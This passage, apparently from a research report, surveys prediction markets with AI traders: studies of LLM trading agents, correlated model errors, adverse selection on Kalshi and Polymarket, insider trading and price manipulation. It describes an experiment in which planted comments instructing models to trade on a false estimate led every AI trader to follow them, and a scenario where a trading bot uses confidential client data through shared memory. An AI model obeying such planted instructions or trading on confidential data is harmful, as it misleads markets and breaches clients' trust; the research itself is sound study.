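In another version, a program cancelled an adversary's bet whenever the right answer already cost more than 65 cents. Accuracy rose to 77% with eight adversaries and to 75% with nine. Begin and colleagues conclude that the rising cost of moving a confident price deters attackers. But the program had to know the right answer to apply this rule, and it blocked adversaries only when the market already favored that answer, so the result is weak evidence about real manipulators.

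### Traders who each know something different

The ten Llama agents had no private information to combine. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) gave three AI traders different pieces of information and tested whether an LMSR market would combine them. Three Yes-or-No signals together determined the answer to each question. The traders traded in a fixed order, so later ones could learn from earlier trades.

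In the easy version, each trader sees one signal, and the answer is Yes if at least two signals are Yes. Trader 1 sees a Yes and should move the price to 75 cents. Trader 2 also sees a Yes, can infer trader 1's signal from the price, and should move the price to $1.

In the hardest version, the answer is Yes if exactly two signals are Yes, and each trader sees only the other two traders' signals. All three signals are Yes, so the right answer is No. Traders 1 and 2 each see two Yes signals and should leave the price at 50 cents. Trader 3 has to reason that if the third signal were No, trader 2 would have known the answer was Yes and raised the price.

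The table shows how often the final price was within 10 cents of the correct value.

| Difficulty | Answer is Yes if | Signals each trader sees | Best four teams, January 2026 | Frontier models, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | at least two signals are Yes | one | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | all three are Yes, but one is No | one | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | all three are Yes, and they are | one | 43.8% | 51.4% |
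| Very hard | exactly two are Yes, but all three are | two | 22.2% | 16.7% |

Most teams were three copies of one model, so copies can combine different evidence when the inference is simple. In the hardest version, the newer models mostly avoided confident mistakes by leaving the price near 50 cents. Letting traders post comments made no significant difference. Teams that mixed stronger and weaker models did no better on average, though their worst failures were slightly less severe.

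### Asset markets with AI traders

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) simulated markets for an asset with a known value, which jumped from 100 to 120 and then fell to 90. Each market mixed copies of one AI model with traders that bought and sold at random. The price followed the value more closely when the models made up a larger share of the market. It did so most closely with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, which traded most aggressively on the gap between price and value, and least closely with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

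They then gave every model the same eight comments each round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. With only AI traders, the price's average error was now five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Each additional AI trader made the same mistake, so adding more of them made the price less accurate. The comments also included instructions to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly measures how readily the models follow instructions. Each condition had only three runs.

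In a separate test of seven models, Ross and colleagues removed the part of each trade explained by the gap between price and value, then compared the remainders. These were correlated enough that no number of models would be worth more than about two independent ones. Pairs of more capable models had more similar remainders, but pairs from the same company were not significantly more similar than other pairs. The result about capability is less certain because the 21 pairs share only seven models.

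*Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) studied a market where forecasts help set the price. In each of 50 periods, six agents predict the next price, and the current price is their average prediction plus 3, divided by 1.05. If all six predict 60, the price is 60, which is also the asset's real value. If all six predict 200, the price is 193, so a shared error moves the price close to the mistaken forecast. Among 15 models, some kept the price near 60 and others produced bubbles. Results in markets that mixed models varied widely from run to run, and bubbles sometimes formed when only a minority of the agents came from bubble-prone models. Some advanced models began to follow trends when the other agents did.

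In Henning, Ojha and colleagues' *LLM Trading* (2025), prices in markets of 20 copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o stayed much closer to the asset's value than prices in human markets did. One of three markets that mixed six models had a bubble. Event contracts limit the feedback between traders' predictions and prices because they eventually pay $1 or nothing, whatever traders predict, although herding can keep prices distorted until then.

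None of these laboratory studies used a model released after spring 2026.

| Study | Models' release dates | Size in parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Begin and colleagues | mid to late 2024 | 7 to 9 billion, and one of 70 billion |
| Galanis, first test | 2024 to December 2025 | 4 and 8 billion for two models, undisclosed for six |
| Galanis, second test | early 2026 | undisclosed |
| Ross and colleagues, markets | early 2025 to early 2026 | undisclosed |
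| Saxena and colleagues | 2024 to December 2025 | 7 to 32 billion for open models, undisclosed for others |
| Henning and colleagues | 2022 to late 2024 | mostly undisclosed |

### Which remedies have been tested

The most evidence supports using **different base models** to reduce shared mistakes. Begin and colleagues compared four small model families and found an average correlation of 0.68 between copies of one model and 0.40 between models from different families. Ten forecasters would be equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones at a correlation of 0.68 and 2.2 at 0.40.

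Larger models show a similar limit. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and found that they were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli calculated that independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%.

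Aitchison and colleagues tried every way of dividing five forecasts among five models, with at most three from one model, on 113 Metaculus questions from 2025. The best team had two forecasts from a model fine-tuned for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Leaving out Grok 4 lowered the baseline score by 1.7 points, although Grok 4 ranked only third on its own. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because each could largely replace the other. They chose the team and scored it on the same questions, so the gain on new questions is probably smaller.

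Giving agents different information has helped in experiments. Galanis's traders combined separate signals when the reasoning was simple, and *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, cites research in which agents with separate evidence herded less than agents with shared evidence. Begin and colleagues found that giving the ten Llama agents different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy.

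**Forecasting before seeing the price** only partly reduces the mistakes that bots share. Llama agents that answered alone had a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.60 to 0.70 for those that traded and saw the price, so most of their similarity came from the model itself. Collecting forecasts before bots see the price is still useful when an organiser wants to combine them with a market, because bots that have already seen the price add less to the market's forecast.

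**Weights that penalise correlation** have the least evidence supporting them in forecasting. Suppose three bots are equally accurate, the errors of A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and C's errors have a correlation of 0.3 with each of theirs. The most accurate average gives A and B 26% each and C 48%. These weights reduce the error variance by about 4% compared with equal weights.

Kohli found that weighting judges by accuracy or estimated error rates closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and independent judges. These methods don't use the correlations between judges. Kohli cites a method that does, and it reduced errors in combining judges' answers by up to 25%.

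A tournament with 274 bots has 37,401 pairs, and 300 questions are far too few to estimate a correlation for each. An organiser could instead average the bots built on each base model, then average those results, which would also limit the influence of an owner with many entries. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) found a pattern that suits this approach in American forecasts of COVID-19 cases. Errors within a family of models often had correlations above 0.95, while correlations between families were much weaker or negative. But none of these studies tested the method on a tournament of AI forecasters.

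## Better-informed participants and adverse selection

A trader who knows something new can correct a price with a single trade, but whoever takes the other side should expect to lose money. Adverse selection is the loss that people who quote prices suffer because better-informed traders are the most likely to accept those prices. The informed trader may have inside knowledge or have done more research.

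### The cost of quoting a price

Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, showed that informed traders create a gap between the buying and selling price even when the market maker earns no profit. Suppose an event has a 50% chance and a market maker quotes prices to 100 traders, each of whom trades one contract. Ten of them know the outcome, and the other 90 buy or sell at random. If the event will happen, the ten buy, along with about 45 of the others. If it won't, the ten sell, and only about 45 traders buy.

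Suppose an event is equally likely to happen or not, and 10 of 100 traders know the outcome while the other 90 split evenly between buying and selling Yes. A maker who sells Yes at 50 cents loses 50 cents on each of 55 contracts if the event happens and gains 50 cents on each of 45 if it doesn't, an average loss of $2.50. At 55 cents, the maker breaks even, because the loss of 45 cents on 55 contracts and the gain of 55 cents on 45 both come to $24.75. If a fraction *μ* of traders know the outcome, the break-even ask is (1 + *μ*)/2 and the break-even bid is (1 − *μ*)/2, which gives quotes of 55 and 45 cents when 10% are informed.

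The maker breaks even, so the informed traders' profit comes from the random traders. The 90 random traders lose an average of 5 cents each, or $4.50 in total, which equals the combined gain of the ten informed traders at 45 cents each.

The trades also make the price more accurate. After one purchase, the maker should put the event's probability at 55%, so the next quotes are 50 and 59.9 cents. Each further purchase multiplies the odds by (1 + *μ*)/(1 − *μ*), and each sale divides them by the same amount. The table shows how many more purchases than sales it takes to raise the maker's estimate from 50% to 90%.

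| Share of traders who know the outcome | Opening bid | Opening ask | Extra purchases needed to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 cents | 51 cents | 55 |
| 10% | 45 cents | 55 cents | 11 |
| 50% | 25 cents | 75 cents | 2 |

More informed traders bring the price to the truth faster, but they also make trading more expensive for everyone else.

### Shin's bookmaker

Informed traders raise the price of unlikely outcomes by a larger percentage than the price of likely ones. If 10% of traders are informed and an event has a 10% chance, the break-even ask on a $1 contract is 12.0 cents, so an uninformed buyer loses 16% on average. If the event has a 90% chance, the ask is 91.7 cents and the average loss is 1.8%. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2005) proved in *Parimutuel versus Fixed-Odds Markets* that competing bookmakers who face privately informed bettors will produce this favourite-longshot bias,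 and that it grows with the number of insiders.

The best-known version of this argument is Shin's (1991) *Optimal Betting Odds against Insider Traders*, which found that a bookmaker without competitors should set the ratio of two prices equal to the square root of the ratio of the true chances. If the favourite has a 70% chance, the prices imply probabilities of 60.4% and 39.6%.

Shin's second model, published in 1992, makes it easier to see why bookmakers shorten the odds on outsiders. Suppose 2% of the money comes from insiders who know the winner, and the rest from a public that backs each horse in proportion to its chance, whatever the odds. In a two-horse race with a 90% favourite, the public puts $9.80 of every $100 on the outsider, and insiders add $2 only when the outsider is going to win. Insiders therefore hold 17% of the winning tickets when the outsider wins, but only 2% when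 the favourite does. With a margin of 7%, the bookmaker's most profitable prices cost the public 5.7% of its stakes on the favourite and 13.1% on the outsider, compared with 6.5% on each if there were no insiders.

Whelan (2023), in *How Does Inside Information Affect Sports Betting Odds?*, argues that insiders do not explain the favourite-longshot bias well. In Shin's 1991 model, the share of insiders has no effect on the ratio of the two prices. The bias comes from disagreement among the other bettors, which makes demand for the outsider less sensitive to the odds. If bettors' estimates of the favourite's chance are spread evenly between 60% and 80%, then after a 10% cut to fair odds, 11% of them will still back the favourite and 33% will still back the outsider. The bookmaker can therefore charge more for the outsider.

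In the 1992 model, insiders are a cause of the bias, but the public bets the same amount at any odds. Real bettors respond to prices. When Britain replaced its tax on bettors with a tax on bookmakers' profits in 2001, off-course betting doubled within a year.

Whelan then modelled ordinary bettors with more realistic beliefs, correct on average and spread 6 percentage points either side of the truth. If insiders placed 2.5% of the bets, the bookmaker could profit only on games where the favourite had more than a 67% chance of winning. At 5%, the favourite needed more than an 85% chance. With many more insiders than that, the bookmaker could not profit on any game, because it would have to offer such poor odds that ordinary bettors would stop betting.

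The evidence from real odds is mixed. *The Favourite-Longshot Bias, Bookmaker Margins and Insider Trading* (Cain, Law and Peel, 2003) found that bookmakers' margins rise with the number of competitors in an event, as Shin's theory predicts. But *On Estimates of Insider Trading in Sports Betting* (Whelan, 2025) shows that the share of insiders calculated with Shin's formula mostly measures the bookmaker's margin, and can be positive when there are no insiders. Shin's method may still be useful for removing the margin from odds, but its estimate of insider betting is unreliable.

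### Bookmakers and winning customers

Suppose a bookmaker offers odds of 1.90 on each of two teams, and a bettor learns that an injury has raised one team's chance of winning to 60%. A $1,000 bet on that team has an expected profit of $140, at the bookmaker's expense. If the bookmaker then cuts the odds on that team to 1.58 and raises the other team's to 2.38, the next bettor who knows about the injury can't expect a profit. The first bet was worth accepting if several more informed bettors would otherwise have bet at the old odds.

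The informed bet was not worth accepting if all the other customers were uninformed and split their money evenly. They would lose 5% on average at either set of odds, so the more accurate price would earn the bookmaker nothing. A bookmaker with customers like these does better to refuse the informed bet and copy its prices from competitors who accept such bets. Pinnacle, for example, has long advertised that it welcomes winning customers.

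Kaunitz, Zhong and Kreiner (2017), in *Beating the bookies with their own numbers*, describe what happened when they won at bookmakers that restrict winning customers. They used bookmakers' odds on football matches instead of making their own predictions. They averaged the odds of up to 32 bookmakers, converted the average into a probability, subtracted 5 percentage points to allow for the margin, and bet whenever one bookmaker offered better odds than the resulting probability implied. If the average odds were 2.00, for example, they needed odds above 2.22.

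| Test | Bets | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Closing odds, 2005 to 2015 | 56,435 | 3.5% |
| Odds one to five hours before the match, 2015 to 2016 | 6,994 | 9.9% |
| Live odds without staking money, 2016 | 407 | 5.5% |
| Real bets, 2016 | 265 | 8.5% |

The authors chose the 5-point threshold because it worked well on the 2005 to 2015 data, so the second row is better evidence. It is still optimistic, because about 30% of the odds on their screen had already changed at the bookmaker's own site. The real bets earned $957.50, which would be a 7.2% return rather than 8.5% if every stake had been the planned $50. With so few bets, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, so the real-money result alone is weak evidence of an edge.

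Within a few months, several bookmakers were refusing the bets or capping them, in one case at $1.25, and Kaunitz and colleagues stopped. They were better informed than whichever bookmaker was slow to change its price, even though they had no special knowledge of football. An AI system that compares prices across sites would have the same advantage, and bookmakers would probably refuse or cap its bets too.

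The British regulator has since measured how common these restrictions are. Rhodes (2025), in *Commercial restrictions by betting operators*, reports that bookmakers had restricted 643,779 of 14.9 million active accounts, or 4.3%. They had closed about half of the restricted accounts and limited the stakes on 62%, with some accounts in both groups. More than half of the accounts with limited stakes could bet less than a tenth of the normal maximum.

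Among restricted accounts, 46.8% were in profit, compared with 25.4% of all active accounts. These figures imply that bookmakers had restricted about 8% of profitable accounts and 3% of losing ones. Most profitable accounts therefore kept full access, perhaps because bookmakers could see that many of their holders had been lucky. The figures count accounts rather than people, and don't show how much each account had won.

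Some bookmakers' odds reflect more information than others', which matters when using odds as a benchmark. A bookmaker that turns informed bettors away can still have accurate odds, but only if it copies them from elsewhere or has good forecasters of its own.

### Who pays the makers on Kalshi

Makers on an exchange cannot ban the traders who beat them. In an example from How Gambling Works' *Kalshi's Favorite Lie*, a maker is offering to sell contracts on the Lakers losing when news breaks that LeBron James is injured. Whoever reads the news first can buy them at the old price. Kalshi compensates makers mainly by charging them a lower fee. On contracts priced at 50 cents, a taker pays $1.75 per 100 and a maker about $0.44. On an otherwise fair bet, the taker's fee alone causes an average loss of 3.4%.

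Bartlett and O'Hara's *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (2026) uses 41.6 million Kalshi trades made between July 2021 and March 2026 to compare "single-name" markets, about one person or company, with "broad-based" markets on subjects such as inflation or the price of Bitcoin. A few insiders may know whether a celebrity will attend an event, but nobody knows where the stock market will close. As expected, a given amount of one-sided trading moved prices further in single-name markets, and almost none of the movement reversed.

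The gap between the bid and the ask was too small to protect the makers. A taker typically paid about 3 cents more than the midpoint. At a price of 50 cents, that covers the makers' losses only if no more than 6% of takers know the outcome. Yet makers won on 63.4% of single-name contracts, gaining 16.34 cents on each winner and losing 23.13 cents on each loser. Their average profit was 1.91 cents per contract, compared with 0.82 cents in broad-based markets.

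Makers profited in single-name markets because takers were too optimistic about Yes. Single-name contracts priced in the forties paid out only 37% of the time. On average, single-name markets traded 4.5 points above the rate at which they resolved Yes, compared with 0.2 points for broad-based markets. This difference helps explain why Bürgi and colleagues found little overall optimism about Yes when they pooled all of Kalshi's subjects. The table shows makers' profits in single-name markets, in millions of dollars.

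| Outcome | From takers who bought Yes | From takers who bought No | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled No | +18.22 | −11.97 | +6.25 |
| Settled Yes | −8.31 | +6.65 | −1.66 |

Makers lost $20.3 million to takers who were right, but this is an upper limit on the cost of informed trading because some of those takers were only lucky. The calculation also leaves out fees and assumes that makers held every contract until it settled. Bartlett and O'Hara checked this assumption in comparable markets on Polymarket, where makers held 92% of their positions until settlement.

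Before the 2026 Super Bowl, Jeff Bezos's stepson mentioned the family's plans at a fraternity event, and members bought No in a market on whether Bezos would attend. The price of Yes fell from about 70 to 30 cents. Makers lost money to these members but still earned $29,274 over the market's life, because other takers kept buying Yes.

The other market was on whether Netflix would say "Warner Bros" on an earnings call. The price of Yes jumped when an executive said "Warner Brothers", but traders who had read the rules realised that only the exact phrase counted. They bought No for 40 minutes while the price of Yes fell from 90 cents to below 40, and makers lost $85,407 during the call. The winning traders needed only the published rules and the call, and a language model could also have read the rules and followed the call.

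Makers can sometimes predict such losses from how one-sided recent trading has been. Bartlett and O'Hara divided trading into blocks of $500 and measured how one-sided the previous 20 blocks were. For single-name contracts priced between 30 and 70 cents, makers earned $41 per block after the most balanced fifth of trading and lost $12 after the most one-sided fifth. The measure did not predict makers' results in broad-based markets, such as those on Bitcoin, where a run of purchases usually reflects a recent price movement that may reverse.

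### If the uninformed traders leave

Bartlett and O'Hara summarise a maker's position in one condition. Let *α* be the share of informed takers, *ℓ* the loss on a contract traded with one of them, *s* the income per contract from the gap between bid and ask, and *σ* what each uninformed taker overpays beyond that. Makers will keep quoting only if

*s* + (1 − *α*)*σ* ≥ *αℓ*.

At a price of 50 cents, *ℓ* is 50 cents. If *s* is 3 cents and 10% of takers are informed, the others must overpay by at least 2.2 cents each. With the same *s* and 20% informed, they must overpay by at least 8.8 cents each.

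AI systems could upset this balance by becoming better informed or by replacing the people who overpay. In the first example, with ten informed traders and 90 random ones, the maker quoted 45 and 55 cents. If 80 of the random traders leave, the quotes widen to 25 and 75 cents, and the ten remaining random traders lose an average of 25 cents per trade instead of 5. If those ten leave too, the maker can only quote 0 and $1. Nobody trades, and the price no longer reflects what the informed traders know.

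Inaccurate AI forecasters could replace the people who left, because a bot that trades on mistaken beliefs also loses money to informed traders. But a football fan may accept a small average loss for an evening's entertainment, whereas the owner of a losing bot has little reason to keep running it.

Kalshi showed no sign of such an exit by early 2026. Single-name trading grew from 0.3 million to more than 80 million contracts a month, takers' mistakes grew larger, and makers' average profit stayed between 1 and 3 cents. But the data do not identify AI traders, so they cannot show what happens when AI systems make up most of a market.

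### Paying for information directly

An operator who wants accurate forecasts can pay for them instead of relying on losing bettors. Under the LMSR, the operator pays by taking a loss, which it caps in advance. With *b* = 250, a trader expects to earn $5.03 for correctly moving a price from 50% to 60%, and $92 for correctly moving it from 50% to 90%. If an AI system spends $3 researching a question, *b* must be at least 149 for a correct move from 50% to 60% to cover that cost. The operator of a yes-or-no market could then lose at most $103.

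Tournament organizers pay for information through prizes. Metaculus' $50,000 for 300 to 500 questions is $100 to $167 per question, similar to the largest possible loss on an LMSR market of this size. Entrants do not trade with each other, so a well-informed bot takes prize money from its rivals but does not make anyone withdraw a quote. This kind of adverse selection therefore does not occur in tournaments, though a related problem arises when entrants can choose which questions to answer.

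Existing exchanges also subsidise makers, but much of the money comes from other traders. According to How Gambling Works, Polymarket has paid makers daily rebates out of takers' fees. This subsidy would shrink if takers left, which is when makers would need it most. Kalshi charges lower fees to firms that agree to quote both sides, and pays other makers a small daily sum in some markets. A subsidy from outside the market, such as a research grant or a company's forecasting budget, would not depend on the number of losing traders.

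### Speed races and batch auctions

Makers lose some of their money to traders who are faster rather than better informed. Suppose a maker is offering 100 Yes contracts at 50 cents when public news raises the probability to 70%. Twenty bots read the news, and the fastest one buys all 100 contracts for an expected profit of $20. Without that bot, the price would have been correct a few seconds later.

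In 2015 the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed that stock exchanges end such races by holding frequent batch auctions. A batch auction collects orders for a fixed period, such as a minute, and then executes them together at one price. In the example, each of the 20 bots would want all 100 contracts at any price below 70 cents, so competition would push the price to about 70. The maker would lose nothing and might have time to cancel the offer.

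The batch period would have to be long enough for slower systems to read the news. Someone trading on a secret would still profit, because no other bidder would know to push up the price. Batch auctions would therefore have helped market makers against bots that react to injury reports, but not against the fraternity members in the Bezos market. A racetrack pool works like one long batch, since every ticket pays the final odds and nobody has to quote a price in advance.

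### Inside information and AI agents

The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) looked for signs of insider trading in all 435,672 markets that Polymarket had settled by March 2026. Among bets of at least $2,500 at prices of 35 cents or less, 14% won across all subjects, compared with 52% in military and defence markets.

This is suggestive but not proof, since the public may have underestimated the chance of war. Many of the bets also depended on the same events. For example, before the American strike on Iran in June 2025, traders placed 19 such bets across three markets, all of which the strike settled. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective also reports that some AI bots look for patterns of likely insider trading and alert traders so they can copy the bets, which moves the price faster and raises the makers' losses.

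Exchanges have different rules on insider trading. Kalshi bars anyone with access to non-public information about a contract's subject from trading it. Polymarket's American exchange largely follows the narrower standard of US securities law, which bars trading on information in breach of a duty to its source. That standard might have allowed trades by people whom Bezos's family had freely told about their plans. Bartlett and O'Hara point out that the stricter rule keeps out trades that would make prices more accurate, while the narrower one leaves uninformed traders paying for insiders' profits.

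Neither approach is simple to apply to an AI agent. Suppose an assistant working for a carmaker reads the company's unpublished delivery figures, and the assistant's operator also runs a bot that bets on car deliveries. If both use the same model but share no files or memory, the bot has no access to the figures. But if they share memory, or the operator has trained the model on the carmaker's documents, the bot may use the figures without being told to.

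A workable rule would therefore have to cover everything an agent can draw on, including its files, memory, tools and training data. The operator could keep confidential work and trading in separate systems and log what each one reads. An investigator could then check whether a trading agent had seen the carmaker's figures, which is much harder to do with a person.

Tournaments need a similar rule for a different reason. An organiser may want an insider's forecast for its accuracy, but the forecast can breach a client's confidence, and a high score earned with inside information is weak evidence of how well the bot will forecast other questions.

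## Manipulation of prices and outcomes

Insiders who trade on what they know push a price towards the truth, but some participants try to distort the price or change the event itself. In price manipulation, a campaign might buy its own candidate's contracts to make the candidate look like a winner. In outcome manipulation, a goalkeeper might bet on the other team and then let in a goal. A contract holder might also plant information, such as a false injury report.

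The campaign expects to lose money on its trades, while the goalkeeper and the person who wrote the false report expect to profit. The goalkeeper's bet also makes the price more accurate, because it moves the price towards the result he is about to cause. A market could therefore have an excellent Brier score even if many of its matches were fixed.

### What it costs to move a price

Suppose an event has a 50% chance and an LMSR market maker with *b* = 100 quotes 50 cents. To raise the price to 70 cents, a manipulator must buy 84.7 Yes contracts for 100 × ln(0.5/0.3), or $51.08. The contracts will pay $42.36 on average, so the manipulator's expected loss is $8.72.

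A trader who knows the true probability can collect that loss. Buying 84.7 No contracts for $33.65 returns the price to 50 cents and earns an expected $8.72. If the manipulator pushes the price back up after every correction, they lose an expected $87 over ten rounds.

Most of the profit from correcting the price comes from the first part of the move. Moving it from 70 to 60 cents earns an expected $6.68, moving it from 60 to 55 earns another $1.54, and moving it from 55 to 50 earns only $0.50. A manipulator who accepts a 5-point distortion therefore loses very little, and other traders have little reason to undo it.

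### Why manipulators might make prices more accurate

Robin Hanson, who invented the LMSR, thinks manipulators usually make prediction markets more accurate. *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) sets out the argument in four steps, using a model where one trader wants the price to be close to a private target.

1. The manipulator's trades depend on the target and carry no information about the event, so informed traders profit on average by betting against them.
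2. The other traders know that someone may be manipulating the price, but they aren't sure what the target is. They allow for the average target in advance, so it has no effect on the price.
3. The less certain they are about the target, the more an informed trader can expect to win, so informed traders bet more and do more research.
4. The extra research makes the price more accurate on average.

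The third step matters most, because the improvement has to come from research that would not otherwise have been worth doing. In the standard model that Hanson and Oprea adapted, doubling random trading leaves accuracy unchanged, because informed traders who don't mind risk double their bets. Suppose researching a question costs a bot $3 and normally earns it $2 in an LMSR market with *b* = 100. If there is also a one-in-four chance that a manipulator has pushed the price from 50 to 70 cents, the bot's expected earnings rise by $2.18 to $4.18, which more than covers the research. The bot will then also correct honest mistakes in markets that nobody has manipulated.

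In *Rah Price Manipulators* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson explains that this claim is about averages. An individual manipulator can still distort a given price, especially if others think the trades might be informed. He adds that the theory depends on assumptions and is not guaranteed to hold.

In practice, correcting a distorted price depends mostly on whether informed traders notice the distortion, have enough money to correct it, and expect to profit from doing so. They may not expect a profit even when the distortion is large, because a trader who sees a price jump 20 points can't be sure that the buyer knows nothing. Hanson and Oprea's *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (2004), an earlier version of the paper, states that its traders are risk-neutral. Kelly bettors are risk-averse and would correct only part of the error.

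### Attacks that faded within hours

In *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, Camerer (1998) tested whether bettors follow a large bet. He placed bets of $500 and $1,000 at racetracks, cancelled them before the race, and compared each horse with another that had started at similar odds. The bets visibly moved the odds and drew slightly more money to the horse, but the net effect was close to zero. Camerer suggests that some bettors took the bets as information, others didn't, and their reactions roughly cancelled out.

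Because he withdrew his money, the experiment shows only that other bettors did not follow him, not whether they would have corrected a bet that stayed in the pool. The modern equivalent is an offer that a trader posts and cancels. In Polymarket's example, the highest bid is 34 cents and the lowest ask is 40 cents, so the displayed probability is the midpoint, 37%. A trader who posts a bid of 39 cents raises it to 39.5% without buying anything, and loses money only if an informed seller accepts the bid.

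Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, studied real attacks on election markets. On 15 October 2004, one trader's sales on the exchange TradeSports cut the price of a contract on George W. Bush's re-election from 54 to 10 within three minutes. Three minutes after the attack ended, the effect was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. A 13-point drop that September took about 45 minutes to fade. In the New York election betting of 1880 to 1944, party operatives bet openly and rivals accused them of announcing bets that nobody had made, but prices returned close to their earlier levels within days.

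The October attack may still have achieved its purpose. An investment of about $20,000 brought wide press coverage, including in the *Wall Street Journal*, where a full-page advertisement would have cost $200,000.

In historical cases, no one knows where the price would have gone without the attack, so Rhode and Strumpf also made random investments in the Iowa Electronic Markets during the 2000 presidential race. Their investments made up about 2% of all trading, and prices typically recovered within a few hours. All of these markets had many observers and plenty of outside information about the candidates.

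### Random trades that lasted for months

Most forecasting questions get less attention than a presidential election. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran a much larger experiment on Manifold, where users create markets and trade in a play currency that users could at the time convert into charitable donations. They randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups, then bought enough Yes contracts to raise the price by 5 points in the first group, bought enough No contracts to lower it by 5 points in the second, and left the third alone.

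The gap between the first two groups started at 10 points and narrowed to about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. Prices moved back faster in busier markets, as the table shows.

| Type of market | Gap after a week | Gap in the other markets |
|---|---|---|
| Some trading in the previous 24 hours | 4.9 points | 8.1 points |
| At least the median number of traders | 6.7 points | 8.3 points |
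| Same question also on Metaculus | 5.3 points | 7.7 points |

Only the first difference is significant at the 5% level. Rasooly and Rozzi also didn't choose which markets were busy, so something else about those markets could explain the faster recovery.

In the plan for a later experiment, Rasooly and Rozzi count only 104 manipulated markets, about one in five, with any trading in the previous day. Traders also had almost nothing to gain by correcting the prices. Rasooly and Rozzi left out any market that would have cost more than $2 to move by 5 points, and near a price of 50%, a trader who reversed such a push could expect to gain about ten cents. The experiment is therefore good evidence that small distortions last in neglected markets, but a weak test of Hanson and Oprea's argument, which assumes that manipulators lose enough to make trading against them worthwhile.

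Automated traders did not remove the distortions either, although bots do a large share of Manifold's trading and look for mispriced contracts.

Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the test with real money in 110 markets between December 2024 and February 2025. They spent an average of $15.72 to move each price by 4 points, and a trader who corrected it stood to gain about 60 cents. The gap between the groups started at 8 points and shrank over the following days, but prices in the Yes group stayed higher on every recorded day. Among markets with recent trading, prices reversed 43% of the push, compared with 51% in the play-money markets. The sample is small, but these results don't suggest that real money alone solves the problem.

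A simulation in the same paper shows why traders may only partly reverse a manipulated price. Eleven cautious traders with limited money and differing beliefs reversed only about 40% of a 5-point push, even though their beliefs stayed fixed. Rasooly and Rozzi expect a push of the same size to last longer in a very large market, because it takes more money to reverse and traders are more likely to mistake it for information. The TradeSports attacks suggest the opposite, but nobody has run the experiment at that scale.

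### When people stop trusting the price

People often manipulate a price to influence those who read it. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues paid some laboratory traders to influence the forecasts of outside observers. These traders tried to move the price, but the observers' forecasts were no less accurate. The manipulators also bore their own trading losses, which discouraged large attacks.

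Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, removed that restraint. Their manipulators knew the answer, had plenty of money, and earned more the worse the observers' forecasts were. The prices became useless, and observers who relied on them did badly. The unaccepted bids and asks still contained information, which suggests that an observer should look at the whole order book, not just the last trade. The experiment had only one session for each set of rules, and Deck and colleagues designed it to favour the manipulators.

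The possibility of manipulation does damage even when nobody manipulates. *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, by Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, describes an experiment in which eight traders bought and sold contracts on which of three states was true. Each trader could rule out one state, and together they had enough information to identify the true one. Four "managers" saw the trades and voted on a policy. They earned 400 points if the policy matched the true state, lost 400 if it was wrong, and earned 100 if they kept the status quo. In some markets, two of the traders would earn 1,000 points if the managers chose a particular wrong policy.

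| Manipulators | What the others knew | Highest price was on the true state | Votes for the right policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | That there were none | 93% | 88% |
| Absent | That there was a 50% chance of some | 95% | 71% |
| Present | That there were some | 75% | 53% |
| Present | That there was a 50% chance of some | 68% | 47% |

In the second row, the prices were as informative as in the first, but the managers trusted them less. Always following the highest price would have earned 374 points on average, but their votes earned 237, which is 37% less. With manipulators present, their votes earned less than the 100 points from the status quo, although following the highest price would still have earned more than 100.

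An AI system that takes market prices as an input is in the same position as the managers, and it can lose accuracy by distrusting good prices as well as by trusting bad ones. It should weight each price by how accurate similar prices have been. Choo and colleagues' results suggest that the ratio between the two highest prices is a useful clue. In the 28 markets with manipulators where the highest price was at least four times the second highest, the highest price was on the true state 25 times.

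### A rich trader and a crowd of followers

In 2024, Polymarket identified a French trader who had bet $45 million on Donald Trump's election. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulates what such a trader can do when the trader is mistaken. In the simulation, one rich trader holds a fixed, wrong view of an election, and 100 smaller traders receive noisy but unbiased signals about it.

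If the smaller traders ignore the price when forming their beliefs, the error in the price equals the rich trader's share of the money times the size of their mistake. A trader with 30% of the money who overestimates the chance by 10 percentage points raises the price by 3 points. The price is the same wealth-weighted average of beliefs that a market of Kelly bettors produces. In the simulations, the error stood out from ordinary noise only once the rich trader held about 40% of the money.

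The distortion grows when the smaller traders herd, meaning that they move their own estimates towards the price. A trader who gives the price half the weight bets only half as much against it. If the rich trader's share is *s* and the others give the price a weight of *h*, the rich trader's effective share of the market becomes

*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *h*)).

The table applies this to a rich trader with 30% of the money and a 10-point mistake.

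| Weight the others give the price | Error in the price |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0 points |
| 50% | 4.6 points |
| 75% | 6.3 points |
| 90% | 8.1 points |
| 100% | 10 points |

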